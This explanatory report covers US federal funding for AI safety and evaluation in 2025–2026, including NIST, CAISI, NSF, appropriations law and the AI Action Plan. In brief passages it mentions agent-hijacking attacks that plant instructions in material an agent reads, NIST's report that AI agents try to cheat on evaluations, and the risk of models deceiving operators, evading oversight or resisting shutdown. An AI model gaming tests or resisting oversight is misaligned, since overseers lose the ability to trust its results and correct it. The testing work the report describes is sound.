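# Federal funding for AI safety and evaluation in the United States, 2025–2026: budget requests, appropriations and what was spent

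## How Congress funds AI testing, and which agencies do it

The United States government funds AI safety research and tests of advanced AI models mostly from the regular annual budgets of a few science and security agencies. The main testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research on, among other subjects, how AI systems fail and how to make them more reliable. Several security departments lend experts to CAISI and do some testing themselves.

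In 2025 and 2026, the White House and Congress both treated the evaluation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a national security matter. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. During the same period, the White House proposed large cuts to NIST and NSF. Congress rejected most of the cuts for 2026, but some money was delayed. Judging whether the government funded this priority takes more than comparing totals, because a "funding" figure in the news may be a proposal that Congress later ignored or money that a law provides but no one has received yet.

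### One dollar, from request to payment

To get money for testing AI models in the next fiscal year, NIST asks the Commerce Department, which in turn asks the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that assembles the President's budget. (The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 of the preceding calendar year, so fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026.) Either can reject the request, usually without the public learning of it. If both approve it, it goes to Congress in the President's budget request, which has no legal force. Congress may then provide more than the President requested, less, or the same amount, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard manual from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

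The House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own version of a bill. NIST and NSF are both funded by the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, which also pays for the FBI, the federal prisons, the Census Bureau and NASA. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) has the full list. AI testing therefore competes for money with prisons and space programs. The committees work through spring and summer, according to *The Congressional Appropriations Process*, and the work can continue into winter. Each committee attaches a report with directions for particular programs. When the two chambers agree on a final text, they add an explanatory statement that divides the large accounts among programs such as CAISI. At any of these stages, Congress can cut the money for AI testing or turn it into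 an earmark, which is money that members direct to a named outside project.

Once the President signs the bill, the money is appropriated, which means NIST has legal authority to commit it. Before NIST can do so, OMB must apportion the money by period or by project, sometimes with conditions. NIST may commit only what OMB has apportioned, and GAO notes that apportionments legally bind agencies and their employees.

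OMB can release money slowly or withhold it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the executive branch's power to withhold appropriated money, and GAO has warned that an agency holding back one-year funds must release them in time to be committed before the year ends. NIST's research money has no such deadline because Congress makes it available until it is spent. NIST can therefore still use the money after a delay, but an engineer whom CAISI could have hired in February might not start until the fall, or might take another job.

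Agencies may not receive all the money Congress enacts. In the law that funded fiscal 2025, Congress labeled $2 billion of the Commerce, Justice, Science money as emergency spending, and made it available only if the President agreed to the label for the whole amount. OMB agreed for $1.441 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). The overview's tables still count the full $2 billion as enacted.

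The agency also writes a spend plan describing how it will use the appropriation. Officials elsewhere in the executive branch review the plan before it goes to Congress. For fiscal 2026, the explanatory statement in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* required agencies to deliver their plans within 45 days of enactment. For an office with no line of its own in the law, the spend plan may be the first document with a firm funding figure, and the amount can easily shrink at this stage. An agency that wants to move money between programs later in the year, which budget officials call reprogramming, has to go back to the committees. If the House and Senate committees give different answers and the agency cannot reconcile them, the request fails.

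NIST obligates the dollar only at this point, by hiring someone, signing a contract for computer time or making a grant. The payment may follow months later, and for grants the gap can be years. Under appropriations law, an agency has met its need when it makes the award, regardless of when the university uses the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts*. NSF can therefore commit a full year's research money when laboratories have received only a fraction of it.

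### Why an authorization is not money

An authorization creates or continues a program and defines what an agency may do. It may also recommend a sum, but by itself it provides no spending authority (Saturno, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, 2023). Naming sums in authorizations became common in the 1920s and 1930s, and under House and Senate rules these sums cap later appropriations. But these are only the chambers' own rules, and Congress can and does fund programs whose authorization has lapsed.

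Congress can authorize far more money than the White House requests. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, but the White House requested about $4 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. A law that authorized CAISI would give the office a list of duties and make it harder to abolish, but it would not provide money for salaries.

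### "No less than" and "up to"

In the explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, appropriators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. The phrase "up to" sets no minimum, so NIST could give CAISI none of the $10 million.

GAO uses an imaginary $1 million construction fund to illustrate the difference between "not less than" and "not to exceed" in the text of a law. If the act reserves "not less than" $100,000 for renovating offices, the agency cannot put any unused part of that $100,000 into other construction. If the act instead allows "not to exceed" $100,000 for renovation, the agency may skip the renovation and spend the money on other construction. In 2002, GAO applied this reasoning to a law that let the State Department give the United Nations Population Fund "not more than" $34 million,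 and concluded that the department did not have to give any.

Neither phrase has that force in an explanatory statement, because Congress does not vote on the statement and the President does not sign it. Under GAO's rule, directions outside an act do not legally bind an agency unless that act or another statute incorporates them. Courts have agreed. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI money for a review connected with the 9/11 Commission, and the explanatory statement called for a report that would consider new evidence. Plaintiffs sued over evidence they said the FBI had left out. The court found that the act funded a review but imposed no duty to report on it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

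Congress can close this gap by writing into the act that money must follow a table in the statement. It did so for only some of NIST's money in the fiscal 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record as *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026). The act gives NIST's main research account a single sum of about $1.25 billion and specifies no amount for AI. But it requires NIST to spend about $405 million of that sum on the earmarks in the statement's table, in the amounts shown there. The outside projects in that table therefore have a firmer legal claim to NIST's money than CAISI does.

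The act also contains a general clause that gives the statement the "same effect" as the explanatory statement of a House–Senate conference committee. The Congressional Research Service thinks such a clause probably does not make the statement law, since a conference committee's statement is not law either.

The language carries political weight and, indirectly, a little legal weight. The act has a section on reprogramming, and under the explanatory statement agencies may not cut the programs it names without the committees' prior approval. An agency that ignores the committees also risks getting a smaller budget the next year or having its instructions written into law. Agencies mostly comply. However, GAO's reading is that an agency can generally give an optional program nothing out of a lump sum, provided that it spends the money on other authorized purposes. In 1984 a federal appeals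 court upheld one such decision by an agency. The threat of a smaller budget probably also matters less when the administration is itself asking Congress to shrink the agency.

### What a stopgap does to a new office

When regular appropriations bills are late, Congress passes a continuing resolution to provide temporary funding, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Appropriations Process*. Funding usually stays at the previous year's level, which is an inconvenience for a large, established laboratory but leaves a new office little room to grow.

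Under a continuing resolution, an office that had 20 people last year and needs 50 would get enough money for only 20. Continuing resolutions normally forbid agencies to start new activities, and careful managers don't offer permanent jobs based on an increase that Congress may never pass. NIST could shift money to the office from elsewhere in its research account, but only by taking it from laboratories that are also stuck at last year's level. A continuing resolution also tends to come without a new explanatory statement, so the committees lose their usual means of telling NIST how much to spend on AI.

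A continuing resolution, normally a stopgap, can fund agencies for a whole year, as it did in fiscal 2025. President Trump signed that year's resolution on March 15, 2025, more than five months into the fiscal year, and it held most accounts in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill at their fiscal 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI had begun work only in fiscal 2024, so its funding carried forward at a level set while it was still hiring its first staff. Flat funding can still help an agency whose budget the White House wants to cut in half.

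### NIST, CAISI and NSF

NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. On AI risk, it mostly writes voluntary guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, and runs evaluation programs, including one on deepfake detection. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 of its 90-odd recommended actions, according to a March briefing by the agency (NIST, 2026). NIST has three accounts in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, and its AI funding comes from the one called Scientific and Technical Research and Services. The money left in that account after earmarks goes to NIST laboratory programs, which covers CAISI and the agency's other research.

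CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models from American and foreign developers. Its staff look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and they measure how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Access depends on agreements with developers. NIST reported that some of these agreements let CAISI examine models before release and waive the terms of service that would otherwise stop testers from trying to break the safeguards. CAISI also chairs a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members come from the Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI has no account or line of its own in the bill.

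NSF is an independent agency that funds research and education in the nonmedical sciences, largely at universities. In fiscal 2024, no other federal agency gave universities more money for computer and information science, according to the House Science Committee. NSF funds slower work that testers later draw on, such as methods for finding out why a model fails, and helps train the graduate students whom an office like CAISI would want to hire. Its job does not include testing companies' newest models for weapons-related abilities. NSF has six accounts in the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, and most of its research grants come from the Research and Related Activities account. Here too, Congress usually puts directions for particular programs in the explanatory statement, where they have the same weak legal force.

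### What testers need the money for

Government evaluators cannot buy most of their tests ready-made. To study agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, CAISI's engineers built a replica of Google's office software from scratch and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that tries attacks, then keeps and improves those that work, to see how much effort it takes to break each model. Each attempt requires running the model again, so computing power is an ongoing cost. People then have to check the results because, according to NIST, AI agents try to cheat on standard evaluations to get higher scores.

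Weapons-related tests also require security clearances, because much of the knowledge needed to write questions whose answers would help build a weapon, and to judge whether a model's replies would work, is classified. Clearances can take months, which is one reason CAISI relies on the agencies in TRAINS and one reason late funding buys less than funding that arrives on time.

Four tests apply to any sum of money for this work:

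1. Did the President request it?
2. Did Congress appropriate it, and did the wording set a floor or only a ceiling?
3. Did OMB release it, and how late?
4. Did the agency spend it on the stated purpose?

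## January to June 2025: staff cuts, a new name and the first budget request

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the AI Safety Institute was about a year old and had never received new money. For fiscal 2024, NIST set aside up to $10 million for it from an existing research budget of $857 million, according to Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024), a presentation by the agency's acting head of program coordination. Under that arrangement, the institute could grow only by taking money from other NIST work.

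NIST's total appropriation fell that year from $1,627 million to $1,460 million, a cut of just over 10 percent. NIST laboratory programs, which pay for the AI Safety Institute, had a smaller cut of $33 million, or just under 4 percent, while the institute was still starting up. Construction money fell by $294 million, more than the entire net cut, while earmarks for outside research projects rose by $160 million.

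In March 2024, the Biden administration asked Congress for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in fiscal 2025. NIST planned to spend the money on the institute, testing infrastructure and benchmarks, but Szakal gave no separate amount for the institute.

Congress never provided the increase. The full-year continuing resolution of March 2025 cut NIST's research account by $223 million, but the Congressional Research Service found that this equaled the total for earmarks in the previous year's bill. Laboratory programs stayed at $857 million. The institute's ceiling of $10 million a year also carried over, according to a letter that Public Knowledge (2025) and 23 other organizations sent to appropriators that May.

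NIST planned to put $10 million of its base research money into AI in fiscal 2025, according to Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2025). The plan covered research, test methods, technical guidance and standards but did not mention the institute, so the $10 million can't be taken as the institute's budget. The presentation, given on June 11, labeled Congress's approval of the year's spend plans as "estimated," which suggests that NIST was still waiting for a final plan with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

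### Threatened and actual staff losses

On his first day back in office, Trump repealed the Biden executive order on AI safety that had led to the institute's creation. The institute survived, but its director left in early February, according to Kowatek's *US AI Safety Institute could face big cuts*.

On February 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees were bracing for dismissal, and that the cuts would leave the AI Safety Institute "gutted." Probationary employees are typically in their first year or two in a job, so an office as new as the institute would have had many. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to roughly 500 people could lose their jobs. Some employees had already received verbal notices, but officials had not settled the final scope. Lawfare later put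 the number at 497. Fortune (2025), which put NIST's workforce at about 3,400, concluded that the institute was "effectively done for anyway."

The administration fired fewer people than that. On March 3, it dismissed 73 probationary employees. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that run the CHIPS semiconductor program, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). That leaves at most 31 from elsewhere in NIST, presumably not including the institute's engineers. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) also reported 73 dismissals. The dismissals came soon after a federal court in California ruled that the government's personnel office lacked the authority to order agencies to fire people, although that ruling concerned other agencies.

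By May 2025, NIST had about 420 fewer employees, according to Szakal, who attributed the decline to deferred resignations, early retirements, buyouts and the loss of probationary staff. The March 3 firings account for only about a sixth of the decline.

NIST continued to lose staff after the spring. Using government personnel data, Zhang found in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026) that more than 700 people left NIST during 2025 and its workforce shrank by 17 percent. Only about 80 of them had taken the deferred resignation offer, which paid employees who quit for several more months, though the data may have missed some. The data showed no completed layoffs at NIST through a formal reduction in force.

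The administration also froze federal hiring in January 2025. At the science agencies Zhang examined, that year's hires made up at most 2 percent of the workforce. For a small office that needed to grow, the freeze may well have done more damage than the firings.

The departures were especially heavy in some of the units closest to AI testing. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which works on AI and cybersecurity standards, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said NIST would "adequately resource" emerging technologies and the administration's priorities, which implies that most of the shortage would fall on other work.

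The laboratory's Computer Security Division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them that spring, including its chief, Matthew Scholl, a source told Cybersecurity Dive. A former NIST official told the outlet the staff had already been overworked.

None of these figures counts the institute separately, so it is unclear how many staff it lost. The mass firing of its newest staff predicted in the February reports does not seem to have happened. But the institute did lose its director, and many colleagues it might have asked for help left NIST.

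### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Lutnick said. However, the institute's guidance and testing agreements were already voluntary.

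Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with developers and would lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on what the department called "demonstrable risks," such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would stay within NIST and work with other NIST units on guidelines and voluntary standards.

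The department put more emphasis on competition with other countries. CAISI was to compare American and adversary AI systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems and track the adoption of foreign models. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task that has little to do with testing but would take up some of a small staff's time.

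Lutnick did not announce the end of any particular test or project. But CAISI's tasks did not include "research on AI safety," which a year earlier NIST had listed as one of the institute's two areas of work, alongside evaluating models' capabilities. Loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct, was also absent. The closest task was a search for "covert, malicious behavior," which the department listed only for adversaries' systems. Because the department used the phrase "such as," CAISI could study other dangers, but the department did not ask it to.

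Observers mostly saw continuity in the renamed institute. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described an institute that would focus more on the potential of commercial AI and continue its safety evaluations. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had lobbied for the institute's funding, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." This view seems right for tests of weapons-related abilities, but less so for broader safety research.

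The department announced no funding with the name change. CAISI had gained several tasks, but its only known funding was still the old allowance of up to $10 million.

### The fiscal 2026 request

The White House had already proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million, or 28 percent, from the fiscal 2025 level of $1,157 million in its budget outline of May 2, 2025. According to MeriTalk, the administration's stated reason was that NIST had funded awards "for the development of curricula that advance a radical climate agenda." The outline had one line for NIST and did not mention its AI work.

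NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) gave the details in June, requesting $831.9 million. NIST described this as a decrease of about $628 million from fiscal 2024, but that includes $303 million in earmarks that Congress had already dropped in the continuing resolution. The remaining $325 million is a better measure of the new cuts the administration was proposing.

| NIST funding, in millions of dollars | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request |
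|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laboratory programs | 890.5 | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 |
| Facilities | 130.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks for research and construction | 394.8 | 303.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 |

Ending federal support for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, would have accounted for $175 million of the $325 million cut. The other $150 million would have come from the research account that pays for CAISI, reducing that account by 17.5 percent.

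Few of the research cuts had an obvious connection to climate. NIST proposed to eliminate its greenhouse gas measurements program and to reduce or end work in environmental metrology, but also to reduce or end programs in atomic spectroscopy, firearm forensics, nanomaterials and health information technology. The general justification was that agencies should meet their legal duties as cheaply as possible and concentrate on priorities such as AI and quantum science.

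The request would also have made it hard for NIST to refill some of the jobs lost that spring. NIST proposed to remove 556 of the 2,499 positions in its laboratories, partly by cutting vacant ones. It expected to spend less on cybersecurity and privacy because of "lower overall staffing levels from workforce changes in 2025." The administration had encouraged staff to leave, and a few months later their departures helped justify a smaller budget.

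Neither CAISI nor the AI Safety Institute appears in the request's text or on the agency's current and proposed organization charts. The renaming came the same month as the request, which might explain why the new name is missing, but not why the old one is. NIST listed AI among its priorities and praised its own work on "technology tests and evaluations," but gave no dollar amount for AI. Under program increases, it wrote "No increases requested."

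There are some signs that officials meant to shield AI work from the cuts. AI was not among the programs NIST planned to reduce. In slides for its outside advisory committee that June, NIST (2025) said it had prioritized critical and emerging technologies in the request. Officials also told the committee about a planned AI Acceleration Center, which would connect NIST, CAISI and companies and produce results in AI adoption within three to four years. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2025) record members asking how spending on the new centers would compare with spending on other work, but no figure in reply.

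CAISI probably would have survived under this budget. Keeping its $10 million would have taken only about 1.4 percent of the smaller research account, and NIST could have doubled the amount without much trouble. But the request did not commit NIST to doing either. The Biden administration had requested $47.7 million more for AI work that explicitly included the institute, while the Trump administration gave the same office more to do but requested no identifiable sum for it. Congress later rejected most of the proposed cuts.

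### The arguments over a smaller NIST

On May 15, 2025, after the White House outline and before NIST's detailed request, 24 organizations asked Congress to provide the $47.7 million. They sent nearly identical letters to the leaders of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees; Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) posted the Senate letter. Anthropic signed, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. The other signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Foundation for American Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and the National Fair Housing Alliance. These groups agreed on NIST funding despite having quite different goals for AI policy.

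The signers argued that any system for governing AI needs reliable ways to measure what models can do and where they fail. They considered NIST the right agency to develop these because it had more than a century of experience in measurement and a reputation for impartiality. They said better tests would help prevent misuse that threatened public safety and national security, and build public trust in AI, which they expected to support further innovation. They warned that NIST was trying to do this after a budget cut of over 10 percent, and in buildings so run-down that researchers had to improvise workarounds.

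The case for measurement is strong, but the budget argument has weak points. More than half of the "over 10 percent" cut was a net drop in earmarks for outside projects, which NIST could not have spent on AI or on its own buildings. Funding for NIST's facilities did fall by $42 million, which supports the complaint about their condition. The $47.7 million came from the previous administration's request, made 14 months earlier, for a fiscal year that Congress had since funded without that money. The signers acknowledged in a footnote that NIST had not yet submitted a fiscal 2026 budget. They also asked for the money to go to NIST's research account for AI work in general, so granting their request in full would not have guaranteed the institute a larger budget.

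In its budget documents, the administration complained that NIST did too many things besides AI testing, but it did not argue that the testing was a waste of money. It was most persuasive on the manufacturing centers, which it said struggled to produce results on a meaningful scale and should support themselves, as Congress had originally intended. NIST's own submission lists a September 2024 audit in which the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the agency had overstated to Congress the program's economic benefits.

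The audit is not relevant to the proposed $150 million cut to research. The administration's case for that cut depended on NIST being able to protect AI testing while reducing other laboratory work. NIST could plausibly have protected CAISI's salaries and computing budget, but it was less likely to preserve the expertise CAISI needed. The Commerce Department expected CAISI to work with the rest of NIST and to evaluate cyber, chemical and biological risks, yet NIST planned to spend less on cybersecurity and biological measurements and to reduce or end programs in computational chemistry and biophysics. CAISI could have kept its full $10 million and still had fewer NIST specialists to consult.

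## July to September 2025: the frontier-risk research the White House said it wanted

In June 2025, the Commerce Department left AI safety research out of CAISI's tasks. A month later, the White House recommended some of that research under other names, with a Pentagon agency in the lead. The recommendation appeared in *America's AI Action Plan*, released on July 23, which advised federal agencies on subjects from data center permits to apprenticeships. Science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the introduction. They wrote mostly about winning a race for global dominance in AI, but also promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI."

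### The Action Plan's promises

The White House called the inner workings of frontier models "poorly understood." Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict and the model hard to use in defense or other settings where lives are at stake. The White House therefore recommended research on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control, and adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's unit for high-risk research, would lead the main program.

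The White House also wanted better evaluations. At an event on the plan that month, Kratsios said that how to measure and evaluate models was "still an open scientific question" (Zhang 2025, *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*). He said the state of the art was "literally having a biologist ask questions to the model." CAISI would lead tests of frontier models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House expected the dangers in American models to indicate what foreign adversaries would soon have. CAISI would also test Chinese models for security problems and censorship.

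AGORA's archived full text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains 13 recommendations that directly concern this work. None includes a dollar amount or a funding source.

| Recommendation | Agencies named | Verb | Sum, deadline or funding source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability, control and robustness** | | | |
| Technology development program | DARPA (lead), CAISI, NSF | "launch" | None |
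| Place in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan | None in this item | "prioritize" | None |
| Hackathon to test AI systems | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF | "coordinate" | None |
| **Evaluation field** | | | |
| Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | "publish" | None |
| Science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Energy, NSF, other science agencies | "support" | None |
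| Meetings on how to build evaluations | CAISI | "convene" | At least twice a year; no money |
| Testbeds for piloting AI systems | Energy, NSF | "invest" | None |
| NIST AI Consortium | Commerce, NIST | "convene" | None |
| **National security tests** | | | |
| Tests of frontier models for cyber and weapons risks | CAISI (lead), other expert agencies | "evaluate" | None |
| National security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies | "build, maintain, and update" | None |
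| Recruitment of leading AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | "prioritize" | None |
| **Chinese and other foreign models** | | | |
| Backdoors, other vulnerabilities and foreign influence | CAISI (lead), national security agencies | "evaluate and assess" | None |
| Censorship and Communist Party talking points in Chinese models | CAISI | "conduct research"; "publish" as appropriate | None |

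The White House used stronger language in its headings than in the items below them. It titled one section "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs," but the items there ask agencies to launch, prioritize and coordinate. The only item that uses the verb "invest" is about testbeds, which are mainly meant for trying out AI in fields such as agriculture and health care and helping move it to market. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, nevertheless describes "a call for major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. The heading supports that description, but no agency could have based a budget on it.

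Elsewhere in the plan, the White House did name sources of money, though they were existing sources rather than new money. For manufacturing technology, it listed research grants, two small-business research programs, the CHIPS research programs and the Defense Production Act, among others. For workers who lose their jobs to AI, it listed discretionary funds at the Labor Department.

The only item with a schedule, also one of the cheapest, called for CAISI to bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST matched this item to a series of public webinars by its Information Technology Laboratory, one of which drew more than 1,700 registrations. The White House had asked for meetings under CAISI's auspices, though the webinars probably reached more people than a meeting would have.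 NIST still listed the AI Consortium, which the White House wanted Commerce to convene, as future work, describing it as "re-envisioned."

The White House left part of the interpretability work to a strategic plan for federal AI research that it described as forthcoming. It had asked for public comments on the plan from April 29 to May 29, 2025, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), and said the plan would cover the next three to five years. The White House does not appear to have published the finished plan.

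Much of CAISI's share of the list repeated tasks Commerce had given it in June. The White House added the guidelines, the meetings, the censorship studies, a part in the hackathon and a supporting role in DARPA's program. CAISI had a named role in nine of the 13 recommendations, and its regular budget was still an allowance of up to $10 million.

### Loss of control under other names

The plan does not use the phrase "loss of control." The nearest terms are "AI control systems," which DARPA's program was to advance, and "use control," which hackathon participants were to test and the White House did not define. The plan does use "malicious behavior," but only for adversaries' AI systems, as in June. The national security risks the White House named, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, mostly come from people who misuse or attack a model.

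The missing phrase matters little where the work is the same, as some of it is. A tool that shows why a model took an action could also show that the model was deceiving its operators. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said each of the three recommendations on interpretability seemed useful for frontier AI security.

However, the White House wanted these breakthroughs mainly so that the military and others could rely on AI in dangerous settings. The research would probably help with loss of control, but the administration did not promise to test models for it. DARPA could make a model much more predictable in those settings without anyone checking whether it would evade oversight or resist being shut down, and CAISI could run every national security test the White House listed without looking for such behavior.

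### The research-priority memos

Two months later, on September 23, 2025, the White House repeated some of these aims in its research priorities memo for fiscal 2027, a document more closely tied to the budget. In this annual memo, the heads of OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tell agencies which kinds of research to favor in their next budget proposals. Earlier administrations regularly sent it in August, when agencies are typically drafting those proposals, according to FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), an article from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.

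In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) put AI first among the technologies they wanted agencies to support. Their "areas of emphasis" included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems," along with robustness against attack. They listed better methods for evaluating AI under "additional priorities" and gave reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples of what to measure.

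Vought and Kratsios attached no agency, sum or deadline to any of this. They mentioned neither loss of control nor tests of whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. They may have left out the tests only because the memo concerns research, while most of CAISI's tests are closer to inspection. Although the memo lists things to fund, they ended it by warning that agencies might have to reorganize funding programs because of "changes in funding levels."

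McKenzie and Zhang (2025) wrote in *FYI science policy briefs* that the memo would "not directly influence federal spending." This is correct, but Vought also runs the office that accepts or rejects agencies' budget proposals, so an agency that wanted money for interpretability research could now quote him in its request.

*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), the memo for fiscal 2028, dated July 21, 2026, dropped AI interpretability, robustness and evaluation. It still used the word "control," but for such things as spacecraft guidance, quantum systems and laboratory experiments run autonomously by AI. The main AI priority became the Genesis Mission, which the administration had launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

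Kratsios and Vought explained that they did not want to crowd "subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant." This argument has some merit for interpretability, since leading AI companies already fund research on it, but it is weaker for evaluation. In the same memo, they told agencies to favor work whose benefits are widely shared and hard for a company to capture, and independent methods for testing companies' models fit that description well.

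Agencies can still propose work on AI safety under broad headings such as computer science, and the new memo did not withdraw requests already made for fiscal 2027. But an agency planning its fiscal 2028 budget had less reason to propose such work, particularly because Kratsios and Vought wanted agencies to set priorities "within budget guidance levels." They set one deadline, giving agencies with at least $3 billion a year for research and development 90 days to submit action plans. These plans would cover how agencies fund and manage science, including longer grants and prizes, but not which subjects they fund. NIST's entire budget is below the $3 billion threshold.

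### How the White House could assign work without money

The White House can tell agencies what to work on without asking Congress, but only Congress can give them more money for it. The White House can expand CAISI's tasks particularly easily because the office has no line of its own in the law.

The Action Plan was not binding. Breaking Defense noted that it was not an executive order and only "recommends" actions. In an analysis of CAISI's workload, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, described it as a "should" and not a "shall." Nobody had to secure funding before the White House published the list.

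Agencies arguably did not need new money to begin. IFP estimated that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account is flexible, far more than NIST would have needed to increase CAISI's small budget. Guidelines and meetings mostly take staff time, and CAISI already had some of the staff and software it needed to test models. Kratsios later defended the broader approach at a congressional hearing, saying the administration was still prioritizing AI research while trying to "right-size" the budget, according to COSSA's *Kratsios Defends Federal AI Standards in House Science Committee Hearing*. NSF's fiscal 2026 request followed this pattern. Zhang reported that it would have added AI money in many of the research directorates it proposed cutting by 40 to 75 percent.

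The record a year later partly supports this view. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by August 27, 2026, the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine more. The audit could not verify the other 33 from public records. Its total is higher than the White House's "over 90" because it divides the plan differently. CAISI's model evaluations were among the items furthest along. Recommendations that depended on appropriations had progressed less, and most of the evidence of progress was documents, announcements and new programs.

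Critics doubted from the start that existing budgets would be enough. In *Trump AI Action Plan*, an analysis for the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, Jarret Cummings noted that the White House had not asked Congress for new money for the plan's research investments. He questioned whether agencies that had already lost staff and money could carry out the plan quickly or well. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Haley Stevens told Kratsios that the proposed cuts to NIST's budget and laboratory staff would hinder the agency's AI work (*Ranking Member Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on AI Action Plan*). Several other House members had similar worries, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026).

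The White House recommended that NIST and CAISI recruit leading AI researchers, but a federal hiring freeze had left science agencies with few new staff that year. The DARPA program and the hackathon also needed people. IFP estimated in 2026 that even with $26 million a year, well above what it had, CAISI would lack the capacity to take part in either. DARPA could have gone ahead alone, and the Defense and Energy Departments had far larger research budgets than NIST, but the White House had specifically asked for CAISI's help.

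Both views can be right for different items. The administration could reasonably expect NIST to write guidelines, hold meetings and test some models with the money it had. But reprioritizing can pay for the recruitment drive and the larger research programs only if someone decides which other work to shrink and then moves the savings. In its fiscal 2026 request, NIST had named programs to shrink but had not asked to move the savings to AI.

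The administration had sent Congress that request a month before it released the Action Plan. The first budget request that could reflect the plan was the one for fiscal 2027, in which the White House asked for more money for CAISI. A new priority can also start without a budget and get one later. The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when the administration announced it, but received a pledge of $5 billion in July 2026, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

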